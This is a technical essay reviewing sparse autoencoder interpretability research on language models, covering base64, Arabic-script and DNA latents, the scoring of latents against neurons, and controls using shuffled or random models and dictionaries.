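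This is good evidence because the explanation follows from the tokenizer's rules and correctly predicts a specific difference in weights that were not used to train the autoencoder. Such a clean difference is unlikely to be an accident. The activations alone would have been much weaker evidence, since an autoencoder could easily separate letters from digits just because they are different tokens.

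But the model could produce this result without a separate unit for digits in base64, by combining two general effects. Recognising base64 would raise the logits of all base64 tokens. A lone digit would lower the logits of the ten digits in any text, since the tokenizer follows the same rule in prices and dates. Because logits add, the combined result would be nearly the same. The second effect depends only on the current token, so the model wouldn't need its MLP for it.

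Bricken and colleagues discuss a similar worry about latents for a particular word in a particular setting, such as "the" in physics. The model might represent the word and the setting separately, with the L1 penalty leading the autoencoder to merge them. They think at least some combined latents are real, because a combination can make sharper predictions than the sum of its parts. "The" makes nouns in general more likely, and a physics setting makes technical vocabulary more likely, but only the combination specifically predicts the nouns that follow "the" in physics.

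That argument is weaker for digits in base64, where simple addition seems to be enough. thebasepoint says that A/1/2364 suppresses digits, but the study reports only that its weights for them are much lower, so it is unclear whether those weights are clearly negative or near zero. Clearly negative weights would mean that the MLP itself helps to rule digits out, while weights near zero would fit a model that rules them out mostly outside the MLP.

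### ICAgICAg

At first, Bricken and colleagues found no obvious rule for which base64 strings A/1/1544 fires on. The first clue was its strong response to the token ICAgICAg, base64 for six spaces. According to thebasepoint, fellow author Brian Chen noticed the pattern and ran the latent's examples through a base64 decoder.

They concluded that A/1/1544 responds to base64 that encodes ASCII text, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Every ASCII byte begins with a 0, which fixes one bit in each of the first three characters of every group of four base64 characters, so each of those three can take only half of the 64 possible values. Random bytes would meet all three conditions in one group out of eight, and in five groups in a row only once in about 33,000.

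Lower-case text narrows the choice further. The first character of each group is then always Y, Z or a letter from a to e, as in Zm9vYmFy, the base64 for "foobar". A small model probably doesn't track individual bits, but it could learn common fragments these restrictions produce.

Decoding an example is difficult because a passage from the training data may begin in the middle of a four-character group. The same word is also encoded differently depending on its position. The base64 for "foo" is Zm9v, but with a space in front it begins with IGZv. Bricken and colleagues therefore looked for the substring of each example that decoded to the most printable ASCII characters.

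Choosing the best substring makes it easier to find text by chance. Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable ASCII characters, so three random bytes are all printable about 5% of the time. Four base64 characters decode to three bytes, and a random 40-character string contains 37 groups of four consecutive characters. If the groups were independent, at least one would decode to printable characters about 86% of the time. A run of 12 printable characters would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of one at any given starting point is only about one in 147,000.

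The top examples for A/1/1544 contain substrings that decode as ASCII, while none of the top examples for A/1/2357 or A/1/2364 do. If the search were only finding short substrings that decode by chance, it should have found them for all three latents. This test is also better than the usual reading of top examples because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of what the examples have in common.

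Top examples are weak evidence of how the latent behaves at lower activations, and they can't show how much encoded text it misses. thebasepoint goes further than the study, claiming that every example on which the latent fired decoded cleanly into text, usually snippets of code. The thread omits the number of examples and how strongly they activated the latent.

The prevalence of code suggests a narrower interpretation, that the latent may mainly detect encoded indentation. Programmers often indent lines with spaces, and a long run of spaces encodes as repeated ICAg wherever the run starts. The tokenizer has a single token for ICAgICAg, which suggests that the pattern was common in the text used to build the tokenizer. A latent that mainly detected indentation would have many top examples that decode as ASCII, but would respond weakly or not at all to encoded prose.

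A program could easily test this by encoding prose, indented code and random bytes, and recording the latent's activation on each. The inputs would need no manual labels, because the program would already have the source of each encoding. The program could also add one or two characters to the start of the prose, which would change the base64 but hardly affect the text. A general latent for encoded ASCII should respond to every version of the prose.

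Evidence from the latent's output would also help. Base64-encoded text is more predictable than random base64, so A/1/1544 should favour fragments common in encoded text. Bricken and colleagues say that all three latents promote plausible base64 tokens such as zf, mF and Gp, but they compare the logit weights in detail only for A/1/2357 and A/1/2364. The explanation for the digit latent is better supported because it has both a mechanism and a matching effect on predictions.

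Both examples show that the method can find distinctions no one thought to look for. A researcher training a probe would have needed to think of "base64 that encodes text" before collecting labelled examples of it. thebasepoint regards this ability to surprise as the true test of a new technique. This ability is a good reason to use dictionary learning for exploration, though a surprising distinction may come from the data rather than from a unit in the model.

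### Similar outputs and different encoders

The three base64 latents have similar decoder directions. Bricken and colleagues combined the directions from A/0, A/1 and A/2 and mapped them with UMAP, which tends to place similar vectors near each other. The base64 latents formed a cluster across the three dictionaries, as did the Arabic-script latents.

They think this happens mainly because related latents have similar effects. The three base64 latents all make roughly the same tokens more likely, so they correspond to similar patterns of neuron activity. Another possible reason is that related features tend to be active together. Their earlier toy models had neither these similar effects nor such dense clusters. In the simplest ones, features push each other apart until they are roughly evenly spaced.

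Nanda's point that the encoder has to distinguish similar latents applies here. The encoder's directions for the three latents are also similar to each other, but Bricken and colleagues found that they are further apart than the decoder's. For example, suppose two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the neurons' activity points along the first with a length of 10. If the encoder used the same directions, it would measure 10 for the first latent and 9 for the second. If it tilted each direction another 15 degrees away from the other, it would measure about 9.7 and 7.6, so a threshold could more safely set the second latent to zero.

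This makes it harder to say what has split. The decoder directions suggest that the three latents are variations on one thing, while the encoder directions emphasise their differences, perhaps including some that have little effect on the model.

### An idealised set of features

Latents for mathematical and scientific prose also split. In A/0, the latent A/0/341 responds mainly to "the" in mathematical text and promotes general words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In A/2, several latents cover narrower subjects. One for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory promotes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". These latents differ in the words they promote as well as in what activates them, which suggests that the larger dictionary does more than sort its input more finely.

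Splitting may also explain why some latents in small dictionaries seem to fire on every instance of a single token, such as P at the start of a word. These latents are odd because the model shouldn't need its MLP to learn which tokens usually follow P. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents for P in different contexts, each with its own predictions. They believe the small dictionary had merged these into one.

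To connect latents across dictionaries, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity of two latents' activations twice, each time using only the tokens where one of them is active, and kept the higher value. This helps when a narrow latent falls within a broad one. Suppose a broad latent is equally active on 1,000 tokens and a narrow one is equally active on ten of them. Their similarity is only 0.1 on the broad latent's tokens but 1 on the narrow latent's tokens. But any two latents can appear related if one happens to be active wherever the other is. The researchers drew a connection when the similarity was above about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the diagram readable, so the exact shape of the family tree depends partly on that choice.

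From these cases, Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an idealised set of features, many of them in tight clusters, that dictionary learning would find if the dictionary could be any size. A small dictionary doesn't have room for every member of a cluster, so it learns broader latents that cover roughly the same features. On this view, A/0/45 summarises base64, and the three latents in A/1 describe it in more detail. Bricken and colleagues compare dictionaries of different sizes to different "resolutions" of the same object.

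If the conjecture is right, researchers wouldn't need to know the exact number of features before training an autoencoder. A dictionary that was too small would still give a useful overview, which might be especially valuable for large models. Researchers could start with a coarse latent and turn to a larger dictionary if that latent seemed to behave oddly, as they did with base64.

The base64 results are compatible with this picture but don't test it very well. The three latents that jointly cover A/0/45 could be closer to the model's own features, or they could be the pieces that best reduce the autoencoder's loss. If the model has a finite set of features, splitting should eventually stop, but Bricken and colleagues found that larger dictionaries kept producing more latents, including rarer ones. This could mean that the model has many more features to find, or that splitting has no natural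 stopping point.

"Towards Monosemanticity" acknowledges that the latents don't form a simple tree, because they can merge as well as split as the dictionary grows. Mergers are hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger dictionary only adds detail.

A feature might also have more than one dimension. A latent has a fixed direction and varies only in strength, but a model could represent some properties as a continuous surface that does not divide naturally into separate directions. A larger dictionary could then keep dividing the surface into smaller patches, which Bricken and colleagues suggest may explain some of the continued splitting. Olah later acknowledged in *What is a Linear Representation?* that research on multidimensional features had shown that some of the group's writing on the subject was unclear.

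In that case, it may not make sense to ask for the "correct number of features". Bricken and colleagues accept this possibility, as well as the more convenient one that a true number exists but an autoencoder of the wrong size still gives useful results. For base64, the many latents in A/2 could provide evidence. If each made distinct predictions about the next token, as the digit latent does, the extra detail would be of some use to the model. If many of them promoted the same tokens equally strongly, the larger dictionary would probably be dividing the input in ways that make no difference to the model's output.

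## From four chosen latents to the rest of the dictionary

Because Bricken and colleagues picked the four latents for being easy to analyse, they also sampled the rest of run A/1. They first set aside 460 of its 4,096 latents, or 11%. Of these, 168 were dead, meaning they fired on none of 100 million examples. The remaining 292 fired on fewer than one example in a million and had other odd properties.

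Bricken and colleagues think this second group is a by-product of training the autoencoder, and say almost none of its latents are interpretable. Nanda found a larger group of this kind in his replication, containing more than half of all latents. Nearly all the latents in that group had the same encoder direction, which reappeared when he changed the random seed, but he couldn't work out what it meant.

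### 412 activation intervals

One of the study's authors, Adam Jermyn, scored a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid relying on the strongest examples, the researchers divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. Jermyn formed one hypothesis about each unit from examples across the range and from the tokens it promotes. He then scored individual intervals against the hypothesis, 412 of them from 162 units, as follows:

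| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is he in the hypothesis? | 0–3 |
| How well do the activating tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the promoted tokens fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, do the others have clearly larger weights? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the hypothesis? | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because the single extra point is available only when the promoted tokens fit imperfectly. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues considered scores above 8 to be "quite interpretable", though they call this threshold very subjective.

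Such a large gap is unlikely to come from the choice of units or from an author's bias toward the method. Blinding only partly protects against that bias, since anyone who knows the hypothesis can guess that a coherent set of examples came from a latent. But even a biased annotator would have had trouble inventing good explanations for latents that had none.

The absolute score is harder to interpret. A latent could score 12 with full marks on every other criterion and only one point out of three for its promoted tokens. Jermyn had also seen those tokens before he settled on a hypothesis, so their fit with it is weaker evidence than the fit for the base64 digit latent, where the tokenizer's rules predicted a particular difference in the weights.

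The hypotheses fitted stronger intervals better than weaker ones, as they did for Arabic script. Sampling evenly from the intervals includes more weak activations than a list of top examples would, but still far fewer than their share of all activations. Suppose that 80% of a latent's activations fall in the lowest interval, and that its description fits a quarter of those and everything in the other ten intervals. The description would fit 93% of examples sampled evenly across the intervals, but only 40% of the latent's activations.

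### Claude's explanations

Jermyn's scoring was too slow for thousands of latents, so the researchers automated a similar test with Claude 2, Anthropic's language model at the time. They showed Claude up to 49 passages for each latent, along with the tokens it promotes and suppresses most, and asked for a short explanation. In a new conversation, Claude used only this explanation to predict the latent's activation on each token of 60 other passages. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and real activations. Latents scored clearly higher than neurons. However, the test can also reward latents that simply respond to one token, and latents from a model with shuffled weights had a higher median score.

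About half of the test passages came from places where the latent was active, far more than in ordinary text. When the researchers reweighted the passages to match their real frequencies, many latents' scores dropped almost to zero. This is a harsh test, because if a latent fires on one token in 10,000 and its explanation wrongly covers 1% of the rest, there are about 100 false alarms for every real activation. The proxies for Arabic and DNA achieved much more than these explanations, because they held up over tens of millions of ordinary tokens.

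In a second automated test, Claude used the explanation to judge whether the latent would promote a given token. Half of the 100 tokens for each latent were random, and the other half ranked just below the ten most promoted tokens, which Claude had already seen. Claude's average accuracy was 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

If Claude rejected every random token, 74% accuracy would mean that it recognised only 24 of the 50 promoted tokens. Poor explanations could be the cause, but the test also penalises narrow latents. If a latent has a real effect on only 20 tokens, ten of them are among the 50 promoted tokens in the test, and interference puts the other 40 there. Even a perfect explanation would then score 60%. The average is good evidence that latents' effects tend to match the text that activates them, but it doesn't show how many latents match as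 cleanly as the Arabic-script latent.

### The 79% of loss recovered

A dictionary could consist of interpretable latents and still leave out most of what the layer does. To measure how much it captures, Bricken and colleagues replaced the neuron activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and recorded the model's loss. They compared this with the loss after setting all 512 neurons to zero:

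```
loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstruction) / (L_zero − L_model)
```

If the intact model had a loss of 3.0 and setting the neurons to zero raised it to 4.0, a loss of 3.21 with the reconstruction would count as 79% recovered. These losses are invented, but A/1 did recover 79%. A/5, the largest dictionary with the same sparsity penalty, has 32 times as many latents and recovered 94.5%.

The researchers warn readers to take these figures "with a significant grain of salt", and their appendix calls the percentage an overestimate because a model with its MLP set to zero may be an especially bad baseline. One likely reason is that ReLU neurons are never negative, so their average activation is above zero and the rest of the model has adapted to it. Setting them to zero removes this average as well as the variation with the text. The autoencoder's decoder restores much of the average through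 its fixed vector, b_d, which doesn't depend on the latents. If holding every neuron at its average gave a loss of 3.5 in the example, the reconstruction would have recovered only 58% of the gap between that loss and the original model's.

Bricken and colleagues also mention, without showing data, that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP reached similarly high percentages. Recovering most of the loss may therefore require only the most common patterns. DNA is so rare that a dictionary without a DNA latent would have almost the same score. The 79% also includes the contribution of every latent in the dictionary, whether or not anyone can explain it.

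### Specificity without a string formula

Most concepts can't be identified by a set of characters, as Arabic script can by its Unicode block. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where they trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Many of these latents respond to abstract subjects that a writer can discuss in any words and any language.

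They therefore replaced the proxy with a language model. For each of four latents, they wrote a description and a scale for rating how well a text fits it. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, then rated about 1,000 of the latent's activations on this scale, and the researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. Plotting the ratings against activation strength gives the same kind of histogram as in 2023, with ratings in place of the proxy's scores. The strongest activations all fitted their descriptions well, and the weaker ones less well.

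A grader can recognise a subject that a string formula would miss, but grading lacks two advantages of the proxy. The proxy's rule is fixed, whereas a grader can read a loosely worded description as covering almost any related text. The proxy also applies to every token in the dataset, so it shows how common the context is when the latent is inactive. A grader who sees only activating text can't provide the base rate that makes the Arabic latent's 81% so impressive.

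The researchers again chose the four latents for their straightforward meanings. They also applied the scale to random latents and to random neurons from the previous layer, and found the latents significantly more specific than the neurons. This extends the result from Jermyn's small sample to a far larger model, with a different judge.

Templeton and colleagues reported only a basic sensitivity check, on one latent. Unbiased text about a concept is hard to produce, and a latent may stand for something narrower than its description. If a latent doesn't activate on text that matches its description, either it misses some instances of the concept or the description is too broad.

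### Sensitivity on newly written text

Tian and colleagues avoided the second difficulty by not using a description. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating passages, had it write ten new ones, and tested the latent on those.

They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 whose automated explanations scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on at most two out of ten. Some of the 82 could have scored low by chance, since each was tested on only ten passages. If every latent had a true sensitivity of 85%, about 13 of the 1,347 would still score 50% or lower, though practically none would score as low as 20%.

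The language model might also have written bad examples. To check, human annotators compared new passages with a latent's real examples, without knowing where each came from. They judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it. These rates are close, so the failures mostly came from the latents rather than from bad examples.

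Only about 6% of well-explained latents had poor sensitivity, but the sample was favourable. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in two million tokens, and latents that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the examples they had fired on. These exclusions removed 79% of latents in the million-latent dictionaries. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 92–94% with about 65,000 latents to 85–87% with a million.

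The method can miss a systematic gap, because the new passages imitate the old ones. If the DNA latent never fires on lower-case sequences, all its examples will be in capitals, and so will the imitations. The latent would then appear fully sensitive. The 2023 proxy also missed lower-case sequences, but adding four letters to its formula could fix that.

Artificial data can avoid both problems. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, pairs each latent with the feature it matches best, and calculates specificity and sensitivity directly. It can do this only for the features built into the benchmark.

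### Latents against simple probes

The 2023 study compared its latents with single neurons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by comparing latents with probes trained on labelled examples. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball, and tried to predict the answers from Gemma 2 9B's activations on the last token of each text.

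The researchers chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers and trained a simple classifier on them. The competing methods, including ordinary logistic regression, used the model's activations directly. The researchers asked whether adding the latents would help someone who already had the competing methods. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, to avoid giving the latents credit for a lucky test result.

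With plenty of training data, the selection favoured latents on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average performance. They also did not meaningfully improve it when examples were scarce, one answer was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, the latents did worse than logistic regression.

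One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". Of the eight latents that best separated the answers in training, one was described as "mentions of living rooms", while another supposedly identified objects and materials related to scientific experiments. The classifier did better on the altered texts with only the living-room latent than with all eight. So a single well-chosen latent can sometimes generalize better than a group, but the classifier's training data gave no way to tell which latent to choose.

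The latents may still be interpretable despite these results. A model may have no single latent for front-page headlines because it has no such feature. But if latents were the model's own units, we would expect them to help at least when labelled examples are scarce, which is why Kantamneni and colleagues tested that setting. The latents didn't help there, which suggests that outperforming neurons was too easy a test. Nobody has reported the same comparison for the four 2023 latents, and latents might well do best on a context as distinctive as Arabic script.

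### Functions read from the weights

In the 2023 model, the path from a latent to the logits is short, so logit weights describe nearly everything the latent can do. A larger model has more layers between the two. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) asked how many latents in such models still have an effect on tokens that can be recognised from the weights alone.

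They calculated each latent's logit weights and looked at the tokens it promotes most. They counted a latent as coherent if those tokens had similar spellings, if the model represented them with similar vectors, and if the effect was concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged over layers, about 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met all three conditions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last.

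The percentages depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose. They set each threshold so that half of the latents in one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, would pass it. The changes from layer to layer are more informative, and they stayed much the same when Liu and Deng moved the thresholds.

The spelling condition also excludes some latents with a clear function. The 2023 base64 latent promotes tokens such as zf, mF and Gp, and the DNA latent promotes AGT and GCC. The tokens in each list aren't spelled alike, so both latents would probably fail the condition. The figure of about a quarter is therefore best read as the share of latents that promote variants of a word.

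Liu and Deng tested whether the weights predict real effects by removing coherent latents from the passages that activated them most and measuring the change in the logit of each latent's top token. In 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the layer, the change was larger than when they removed a comparable latent that had failed the conditions. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for coherent latents and at most 0.13 for the others. The test covered only each latent's strongest activations, so it doesn't show what weaker ones do.

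Other latents act on attention in the following layer. Some change which tokens a position attends to, and others change how much attention it receives. Removing them altered attention in the predicted place far more than removing comparable latents did. The one-layer transformer can't have such latents, because it has no attention after its MLP. In larger models, a latent with meaningless logit weights may still have a function that someone checking only its promoted tokens would miss.

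### Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic letters

The Arabic latent responds to a script that several languages share. *One Language, Two Scripts* tested whether latents in larger models respond to script or meaning. It used 30 Serbian sentences, a paraphrase of each, and 30 unrelated sentences, all written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and ran them through five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For each pair of texts, it divided the number of latents active on the last token of both texts by the number active on the last token of at least one.

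| Model size | Same sentence, other script | Paraphrase, same script | Unrelated sentence, other script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.41–0.42 |
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.32 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.52–0.53 | 0.24–0.25 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.52–0.53 | 0.23 |
| 27B | 0.65 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, changing the script alters the active latents more than rewording the sentence does, but in models with 4 billion or more parameters, rewording has the larger effect. The study's abstract reports only that rewording has the larger effect, which is true of the average over all models. The 2023 transformer is far smaller than any of these models, so a latent organised around script fits the trend.

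Script latents could still exist with an overlap of 0.65. If each version of a sentence activated 100 latents, about 79 would be the same and 21 would differ, and the study doesn't identify which ones. Using only the last token may also raise the overlap. If the sentences end in a full stop, that token is identical in both alphabets, and the model has already read the whole sentence by then. Script probably matters more in the middle of a word, where the model has to produce the next letters.

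### The five claims beyond the four cases

Specificity is the best-supported claim about latents that have no formula. Human and automated judges both found randomly chosen latents more specific than neurons, in a tiny model and in a commercial one. This finding applies mainly to strong activations, and without a base rate it is less precise than the specificity claim for Arabic script.

Evidence from a larger model also suggests that most latents don't correspond to single neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared a random set of latents with every neuron in all earlier layers, and for 82% of the latents, the best correlation with any neuron was 0.3 or lower. The remaining 18% may include some latents that largely duplicate a neuron.

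There is good evidence that latents promoting a recognisable group of tokens have appropriate effects on the model's output. For other latents, researchers must first define what effect would be appropriate, and the attention tests are a start. Pinning adds little evidence here, because Templeton and colleagues sometimes held latents at five or ten times their highest observed activation, well outside the model's normal operation.

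High sensitivity has been shown only for common latents whose activating examples still activate them after being shortened, and only on text similar to those examples. Sensitivity has not been tested for the other four fifths of latents in the largest dictionaries that Tian's group examined.

None of these later studies tested whether individual latents reappear in an independently trained model. That test would require training a large model a second time from a different seed, and a dictionary for each model.

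## Tests of whether latents reflect the model or its data, 2023 to 2026

Arabic letters, runs of A, T, C and G, and base64 strings are easy to distinguish from other text without a model. Patterns this strong will affect almost any set of numbers computed from the text, so an autoencoder may pick them up even if the model never learned to use them. Bricken and colleagues raise this concern because the autoencoder's only input is the neurons' activations, which depend on both the text and what the model does to it. Researchers have since tried to separate the two influences by randomising the model, randomising the dictionary, and looking for the same latents in separately trained models.

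### A transformer with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries within each of transformer A's trained weight matrices, then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations.

Many of its latents respond to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fire on parts of one kind of text, such as computer code or LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics), but the researchers could not make much sense of which parts. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would produce.

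The two automated tests gave opposite results. On promoted tokens, Claude's median accuracy for the shuffled model's latents was 50%, no better than guessing and far below its accuracy for A/1. On activations, the shuffled model's latents had a higher median score than A/1's, so by that measure they were more interpretable even though shuffling had destroyed what the model had learned.

Bricken and colleagues explain this by dividing the latents into two clusters. They call a latent "single token" if the same token has the largest activation in all 20 of its strongest examples. The shuffled model has more of these latents than A/1, and they tend to fire on that same token even at their weakest activations, so an explanation such as "fires on the word span" predicts their activations almost perfectly. Among the remaining latents, A/1's score better than the shuffled model's, which score about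 as badly as neurons.

A median can easily hide this. Suppose that 60 of every 100 latents in the shuffled model are single-token latents with a score of 0.8, and the other 40 score 0.2. If A/1 has 20 single-token latents with a score of 0.8 and 80 others with a score of 0.6, the medians are 0.8 for the shuffled model and 0.6 for A/1. (These figures are invented.)

The shuffled model's manual scores also fall into two clusters, one at zero and one above it. A/1 scores higher overall, partly because the rubric gives points for promoted tokens and the shuffled model earned none of these. Without those points, a latent can score at most 11 out of 14.

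A shuffled model produces single-token latents presumably because shuffling gives each token an arbitrary starting vector, so the letters of one script no longer have similar vectors. A direction equally close to 40 unrelated vectors at right angles has a cosine similarity of only 1/√40, or 0.16, with each of them. A single latent for all 40 letters would therefore reconstruct none of them well, and the autoencoder achieves better reconstruction with a separate latent for each common token.

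### Hebrew in a shuffled model

Bricken and colleagues don't name a latent for Arabic script, DNA, Hebrew or base64 in the shuffled model, or say whether they looked for one. This leaves a gap in the evidence for all four cases, although their online browser includes the shuffled model's latents.

Such a latent would not be surprising, because shuffled attention still brings in information from earlier tokens, and some contexts repeat the same few tokens many times. Suppose that the tokenizer splits every letter in a Hebrew passage into two tokens, so that `\xd7` makes up half of the last 20 tokens, and that attention averages those 20 tokens equally. If every token has a random vector of length 1, at right angles to the others, the ten copies of `\xd7` contribute a vector of length 0.5, while the ten second halves, if all different, contribute one of length √10/20, or about 0.16. The average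 has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the vector for `\xd7`, and it will point in nearly the same direction in every such Hebrew passage. In an English passage with 20 different tokens, the average has a length of about 0.22, and its direction varies between passages.

An autoencoder could turn this steady signal into a latent that fires throughout Hebrew text, including on spaces and full stops. Arabic and DNA also use few distinct tokens, while base64 uses more, so its signal should be weaker. So A/1/3450 firing on a full stop in an Arabic passage shows that attention has carried information forward, but not that the model learned to do this for Arabic.

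Researchers could settle this with little work by computing the correlation between the original study's Arabic proxy and every latent in the shuffled dictionary, then comparing the highest value with the 0.74 for A/1/3450. A value close to 0.74 would mean that A/1/3450's activations are almost no evidence of learning. A much lower value would show that training matters even for a context as distinctive as a script.

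### Random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made a similar comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of each trained model and of four altered versions:

- In the first version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix it came from.
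- In the second, they did the same but kept the trained matrices that convert tokens into vectors and vectors into logits.
- In the third, they used the model's actual starting weights, from before any training.
- As a control, they kept the trained model but gave it a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so that even two copies of the same word had nothing in common.

The second version is not fully random, because it keeps any similarity that training has created between the vectors for Arabic letters. The control removes the consistent link between a word and its vector, so automated explanations of its latents should fail.

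For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents and had the language model Llama 3.1 70B explain them. They then marked tokens that had activated the latent in some further passages and tokens that had not in others, and had the model use the explanation to identify the correctly marked passages. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

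In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. On measures of reconstruction, the random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control. Heap and colleagues got similar results on some of the models when they trained the autoencoder on ten times as much data or used other dictionary sizes.

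Heap and colleagues say the 2023 scores separated trained from random models well. This is true of the test on promoted tokens, but in the test on activations the shuffled model scored higher than the trained one. The two studies therefore agree more closely than they suggest.

One example latent from a random model fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Its automatic explanation describes nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Anyone who read only that explanation would think the latent represents an abstract concept, when it responds to a single token.

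Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. The entropy is zero if a single token accounts for all the activation, and rises as more tokens share it. It increased from layer to layer in trained models but stayed lower in random models. Latents in random models also became harder to explain as they responded to more tokens. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched a clear explanation.

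The four latents from 2023 fit that description well, since each responds to many tokens that share one simple property. This is some evidence that they come from training, but it is indirect. The comparison covers latents in general, and contexts with a small, distinctive set of tokens may be exceptions.

Heap and colleagues also suggest why random models give such good scores. Suppose that a list of sparse properties **z** (which words are present, for instance) determines an input vector through a matrix D, with some noise added. Multiplying the input by a random weight matrix W gives:

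```
input:     x   = D z + noise
output:    W x = (W D) z + W × noise
```

The same sparse list of properties determines the output, but with different directions. Dictionary learning can therefore be used to look for the properties in the output as in the input, provided that the weight matrix W keeps their directions distinct enough. ReLU makes this argument inexact, but experiments with small random networks suggested that the sparse structure remains, and that random networks may even make their input look sparser. Heap and colleagues do not determine which of these effects explains their main result.

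They contrast language with chess, where earlier work found that autoencoders extract much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A rare word is already a sparse, meaningful item in the input, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not correspond to anything sparse in the game record. Arabic script and DNA are much like rare words in this respect, since their tokens identify them before the model processes them.

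Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score for automated explanations doesn't show that the latents reflect learned computation. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models.

### Random dictionaries on trained models

A dictionary may also look good because it contains so many latents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by keeping the model trained and restricting what the autoencoder could learn. They mainly used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents, and they compared full training with three alternatives:

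- With a frozen decoder, each latent keeps a random direction, but the encoder can learn when the latent should fire.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each latent stay random, while the threshold and direction can change.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

The table averages results over three seeds for one type of autoencoder, with about 160 latents active per token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Probing measures how accurately the single best latent classifies text by properties such as sentiment or language, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing swaps latents between two subjects, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still predicting that people there speak French.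 The editing score averages success at changing the one fact and success at preserving the others.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88 on automated explanations of when latents fire, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. About 30% of latents with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7, even though their activation patterns came from random weights.

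Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the restricted dictionaries "match" fully trained ones. The closest scores on probing and causal editing come from different dictionaries. The frozen decoder is the best of the three at probing but the worst at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder has the best editing score but loses 0.06 on probing. Full training was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on these two measures, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The differences are still small enough to be a serious problem for the metrics, since few people would have expected random directions to come within 0.03 of learned ones on probing.

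An edit that changes nothing would get an editing score of 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the target fact and 1 for preserving the others. On the later Gemma layer and on Llama, even the fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One restricted dictionary for Llama explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, yet its editing score was 0.485. Only the scores on layer 12 of Gemma are high enough for a comparison to be very informative.

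There, the soft-frozen decoder matches full training, but its latents can still learn a large part of a real feature's direction. The restriction keeps each latent's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. If **r** is the starting direction and **t** is the direction of a feature at right angles to it, the unit vector 0.8**r** + 0.6**t** satisfies the restriction and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent has practically no chance of being able to point straight at an arbitrary feature, but that calculation does not rule out partial learning. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity with **t** from 0.6 to 0.31. The causal editing score then fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so partial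 learning may not be the whole explanation.

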